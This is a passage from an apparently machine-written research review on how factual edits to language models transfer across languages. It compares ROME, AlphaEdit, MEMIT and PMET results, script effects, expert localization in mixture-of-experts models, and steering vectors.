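Verma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out shared multilingual representations. Schut and colleagues found some evidence of sharing when they used causal tracing, which located facts about cities in similar layers of Aya-23-35B across languages. But a fact could pass through the same layer in English and Hindi and still need a different correction there in each language. This is the case in the swap test where the location is right but the direction is wrong.

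### Edits that worked in English

AlphaEdit is a better test of transfer, because its edits to Llama worked almost perfectly in English. On CounterFact, it scored 96.99 in English, 89.61 in German, 58.74 in Hindi, 54.08 in Urdu and 57.86 in Chinese. As with ROME, a score near 50 may mean the edits did very little.

The paper also gives the average change in the log of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's. The table converts these changes into factors, where 1 means no effect.

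| Language tested | Effect of an English edit | Effect of a native edit |
|---|---|---|
| English | × 2,600 | × 2,600 |
| German | × 100 | × 8 |
| Hindi | × 1.3 | × 2.3 |
| Urdu | × 1.2 | × 2.0 |
| Chinese | × 1.2 | × 3.3 |

The difference between German and the other three languages is much larger here than in the scores. English edits hardly changed the Hindi, Urdu and Chinese answers, even though the researchers had chosen the layers for these edits based on how well the edits carried over.

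But native edits were weak in these languages too. A Hindi edit only roughly doubled the odds of the new answer in Hindi, while an English edit multiplied them by thousands in English. The tool may be poorly suited to Hindi prompts in this model, so the failure of English edits there is weak evidence about whether the two languages share a route. In German, an English edit worked far better than a German one, which would be surprising if the two languages used separate routes.

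In Gemma, by contrast, AlphaEdit edits made in English on CounterFact had a larger effect in all four other languages than edits made in those languages. In Hindi, English edits raised the odds of the new answer by a factor of more than 5,000, compared with about 300 for Hindi edits. This could be strong transfer, but AlphaEdit may instead have disturbed Gemma broadly rather than changing particular facts. On zsRE, another set of factual questions, its English edits had almost no effect in English, and its German edits changed Hindi answers more than German answers.

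### Chinese edits and English edits

Researchers often build multilingual tests by translating English ones, which fills them with names familiar mainly to English speakers. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) instead wrote 1,010 edits in Chinese on subjects such as Chinese literature and history, and then produced English versions. They edited four models in Chinese, English or both.

The table shows results for about 1,000 facts edited in Llama3-8B with MEMIT and with PMET, a related editor. Each figure is the percentage of tokens in the new answers that the model predicted correctly.

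| Language of the edits | MEMIT, tested in Chinese | MEMIT, tested in English | PMET, tested in Chinese | PMET, tested in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 | 41.8 | 19.5 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 | 43.2 | 19.6 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 | 43.2 | 19.9 |

MEMIT's edits probably carried over very little between English and Chinese in either direction. MEMIT scored 44.4% in Chinese after English edits and 19.6% in English after Chinese edits. PMET scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited, so these are probably close to the scores of a model without any working edit. MEMIT's higher score in Chinese therefore probably doesn't show that English edits carry over better than Chinese ones.

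Hu and colleagues then compared the weight changes that MEMIT made at layer 12. The changes for Chinese and English were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity of 0.027 to 0.042). Editing both languages together produced a change close to the sum of the two separate ones (cosine similarity above 0.97). They conclude that the model stores knowledge for each language in separate subspaces, meaning sets of directions that barely overlap.

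The measurements do not establish that much. A weight change in this layer consists of tens of millions of numbers, and two unrelated changes with that many numbers are almost always nearly orthogonal. The low similarity shows that MEMIT made different weight changes for the two languages, but it might also do so for two English paraphrases. The additivity may follow partly from MEMIT's formula, which calculates many edits together and nearly adds them up when each is small. The analysis covers one pair of languages, one layer and one editor. The behavioural result is more useful because native edits worked reasonably well in both languages, unlike Verma and colleagues' native edits in Hindi.

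### Shared alphabets

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested more languages in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, using 35,000 facts across 13 languages and seven scripts. In each language, they took 500 facts that a model recalled correctly, edited the model to give a false answer, and checked whether it gave the same false answer in the other languages. They required an exact match, a much stricter test than comparing two probabilities.

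The edits carried over mainly between languages that share a script. In Mistral-7B, an average of 37.6% carried over within a script. Across scripts, the highest rate for any model was 8.4%, in BLOOM-7B. Yet when BLOOM gave the correct answer in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time. Ifergan and colleagues conclude that a model can answer consistently in two languages without using a shared representation. The pattern was similar across editing methods, with a correlation of 0.87 between their results.

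Edits that fail even in the language they were made in cannot explain all of the poor transfer between languages. In one of the models, a version of Mistral with further training in Hebrew, edits succeeded 90% of the time in Hebrew and 83% in English, but Hebrew edits carried over to English only 10% of the time, and English edits to Hebrew only 6%.

ROME's formula suggests that whether an edit carries over to another language may depend more on spelling than on where the model stores the fact. An edit responds to the key, which comes from the subject's name. "Bach" is spelled the same in English and Italian but not in Hebrew, so the English and Italian keys are probably much more alike. Some answers, such as "Madrid", are also spelled the same in both languages. An edit that tied one string of letters to another would therefore seem to carry over between English and Italian but fail in Hebrew,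 even if the model kept a single representation of the composer. This is an inference from the formula. Comparing names that keep their spelling across two languages with names that change it, such as "London" and the Italian "Londra", would test it.

Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that editing is an imperfect probe. Their methods change only the middle layers, so they may miss links between languages elsewhere in the network. There may also be several ways to change an answer, some of which carry over better than others. Some edits carried over between languages with different scripts. For example, 28% of BLOOM's Italian edits worked in Hindi.

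### When models unify facts across languages

Spelling cannot be the whole explanation, because models can keep two languages separate even when every name is spelled the same in both. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* by training very small transformers, with about two million parameters, on two invented languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates for stating where and when people were born and died. The names, cities and years were identical in both.

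The models saw some facts in both languages and others in only one. After training, they recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The difference depended on whether the model had come to represent a fact in the same way in both languages. Blum and colleagues measured this with a score:

unification score = average of (similarity of a fact's states across languages / similarity within one language)

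The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language, and it was already informative early in training.

Two properties of the training text limited transfer between the languages. One was how much the language of a text revealed about the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can use the language to improve its early guesses. Transfer improved when the researchers added facts that evened out these differences, even without more facts that appeared in both languages. It got worse when they added the same facts in a way that increased the differences.

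The other property was how easily the model could recognize the language. The researchers switched from whole words to single characters as tokens and compared text in which both languages used lower-case letters with the same text in which the second language used capitals, making it easy to recognize. Models transferred facts better when both languages used lower case. A unique script such as Greek or Hebrew also identifies the language from the first letter, which would explain why transfer follows script more closely than language family. In four current open models, the overlap between a language's tokens and those of English also predicted how consistently the model answered in the two languages, with an average correlation of 0.69.

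These experiments help reconcile some of the conflicting evidence on whether languages share facts within a model. A model may unify its facts for English and German but not for English and Persian. It may also unify only some kinds of fact, as one of the small models transferred years perfectly but not cities. A repair that works for years in a second language could therefore fail for cities, even if the repair method is sound.

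Such small models, trained on only four kinds of fact, may not behave like large ones. Real languages also differ in grammar and in how they spell names, and large models learn dozens of them at once. The experiments did not test repairs either, but they offer a good setting for such a test because the researchers know exactly which language the model learned each fact in. They could test whether a fact learned in one language is recoverable in the other by adding a vector that shifts the model's state from the second language towards the first.

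### Finding components by comparing languages

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used recall errors to locate knowledge in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These models divide each MLP layer into 128 smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses eight experts per layer for each token. If a model answers a question correctly in English and Romanian but not in Bengali, the experts it uses only for the correct answers may be the ones that retrieve the fact.

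The method works as follows:

1. Ask the same question in up to 42 languages, and sort the languages by whether the answer is right.
2. Average each expert's weight over all the tokens in the question and the answer, and subtract its usual weight for that language.
3. Leave out the first and last few layers, and experts that are active for many different questions.
4. Keep up to 25 experts that the model uses significantly more in the languages where it succeeds.

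When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off the selected experts, about 20 out of 6,000, in over 40% of cases the model no longer answered correctly. This ablation shows that the experts matter for answers the model was getting right, but not that using them in Bengali would correct the Bengali answer.

Some of the experts may also be active as a result of the right answer rather than cause it. The averages include the tokens of the answer itself, so an expert that responds to the words "Homo habilis" would stand out because the model wrote them. The model also fails on these facts in some languages even without interference, so a small disturbance might be enough to lose them. However, with interference the model still answered correctly in more than half of cases, which the researchers attribute to redundant and widely spread storage.

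The method could lead directly to a repair. A researcher could use some languages to find the experts, force the router to select them in a language where the model fails, and check whether the answer becomes correct. Leaving that language out of the search would make this a proper test of transfer. The experiment would also test the method's assumption that the fact is mostly shared across languages and that the model fails because the router selects the wrong experts.

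### Why steering may carry over better than an edit

ROME's formula suggests one reason why steering vectors and retrained heads have done better across languages than edits. An edit adds α *r*<sub>1</sub> to the layer's output, where α depends on how closely the new key resembles the old one. A steering vector does not depend on a key, because researchers add it at a chosen layer and token whatever the prompt is. This amounts to an α of 1 in every language. Retrained heads likewise act on any prompt that uses them.

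The second reason is that the two interventions contain different information. The edit's *r*<sub>1</sub> leads to one answer about one subject, in the words of one language. Lu and colleagues' recall vector is an average over many facts and contains no particular answer. It makes the model more likely to retrieve a fact it already holds. A change in access could therefore help with both a Korean question about currencies and a Spanish one about musicians, while an edit has to be right for each fact and each language separately.

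The interventions differ by design, but the alignment experiment supports only part of the inference that these differences explain the results. Raising α from near zero to between 0.5 and 0.9 did not consistently improve edits in other languages, so reach alone is not enough, and the edit's content may matter more.

The comparison is also uneven because the edits usually had to replace a correct answer, while steering and head retraining did not. Lu and colleagues' vectors never had to transfer to a new language, and most of the gain from Sun and colleagues' training in Japanese was limited to Japanese. Methods that change access to facts on every prompt can also disrupt answers that were already right.

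A fair comparison would use facts that a single model gets right in English but wrong in Hindi. Researchers would fit a steering vector, a set of retrained heads and a ROME edit using English and other languages but no Hindi, then test all three on the Hindi errors alongside versions fitted on Hindi. A simpler experiment would test whether an edit fails in Hindi because its key doesn't match the Hindi name or because of what the edit adds. It would bypass the key by adding all of *r*<sub>1</sub> directly to the layer's output at the Hindi name. If the model then gave the right answer in Hindi, the key was the obstacle. If it gave the right answer in English, the edit had supplied the fact but not the Hindi word for it.
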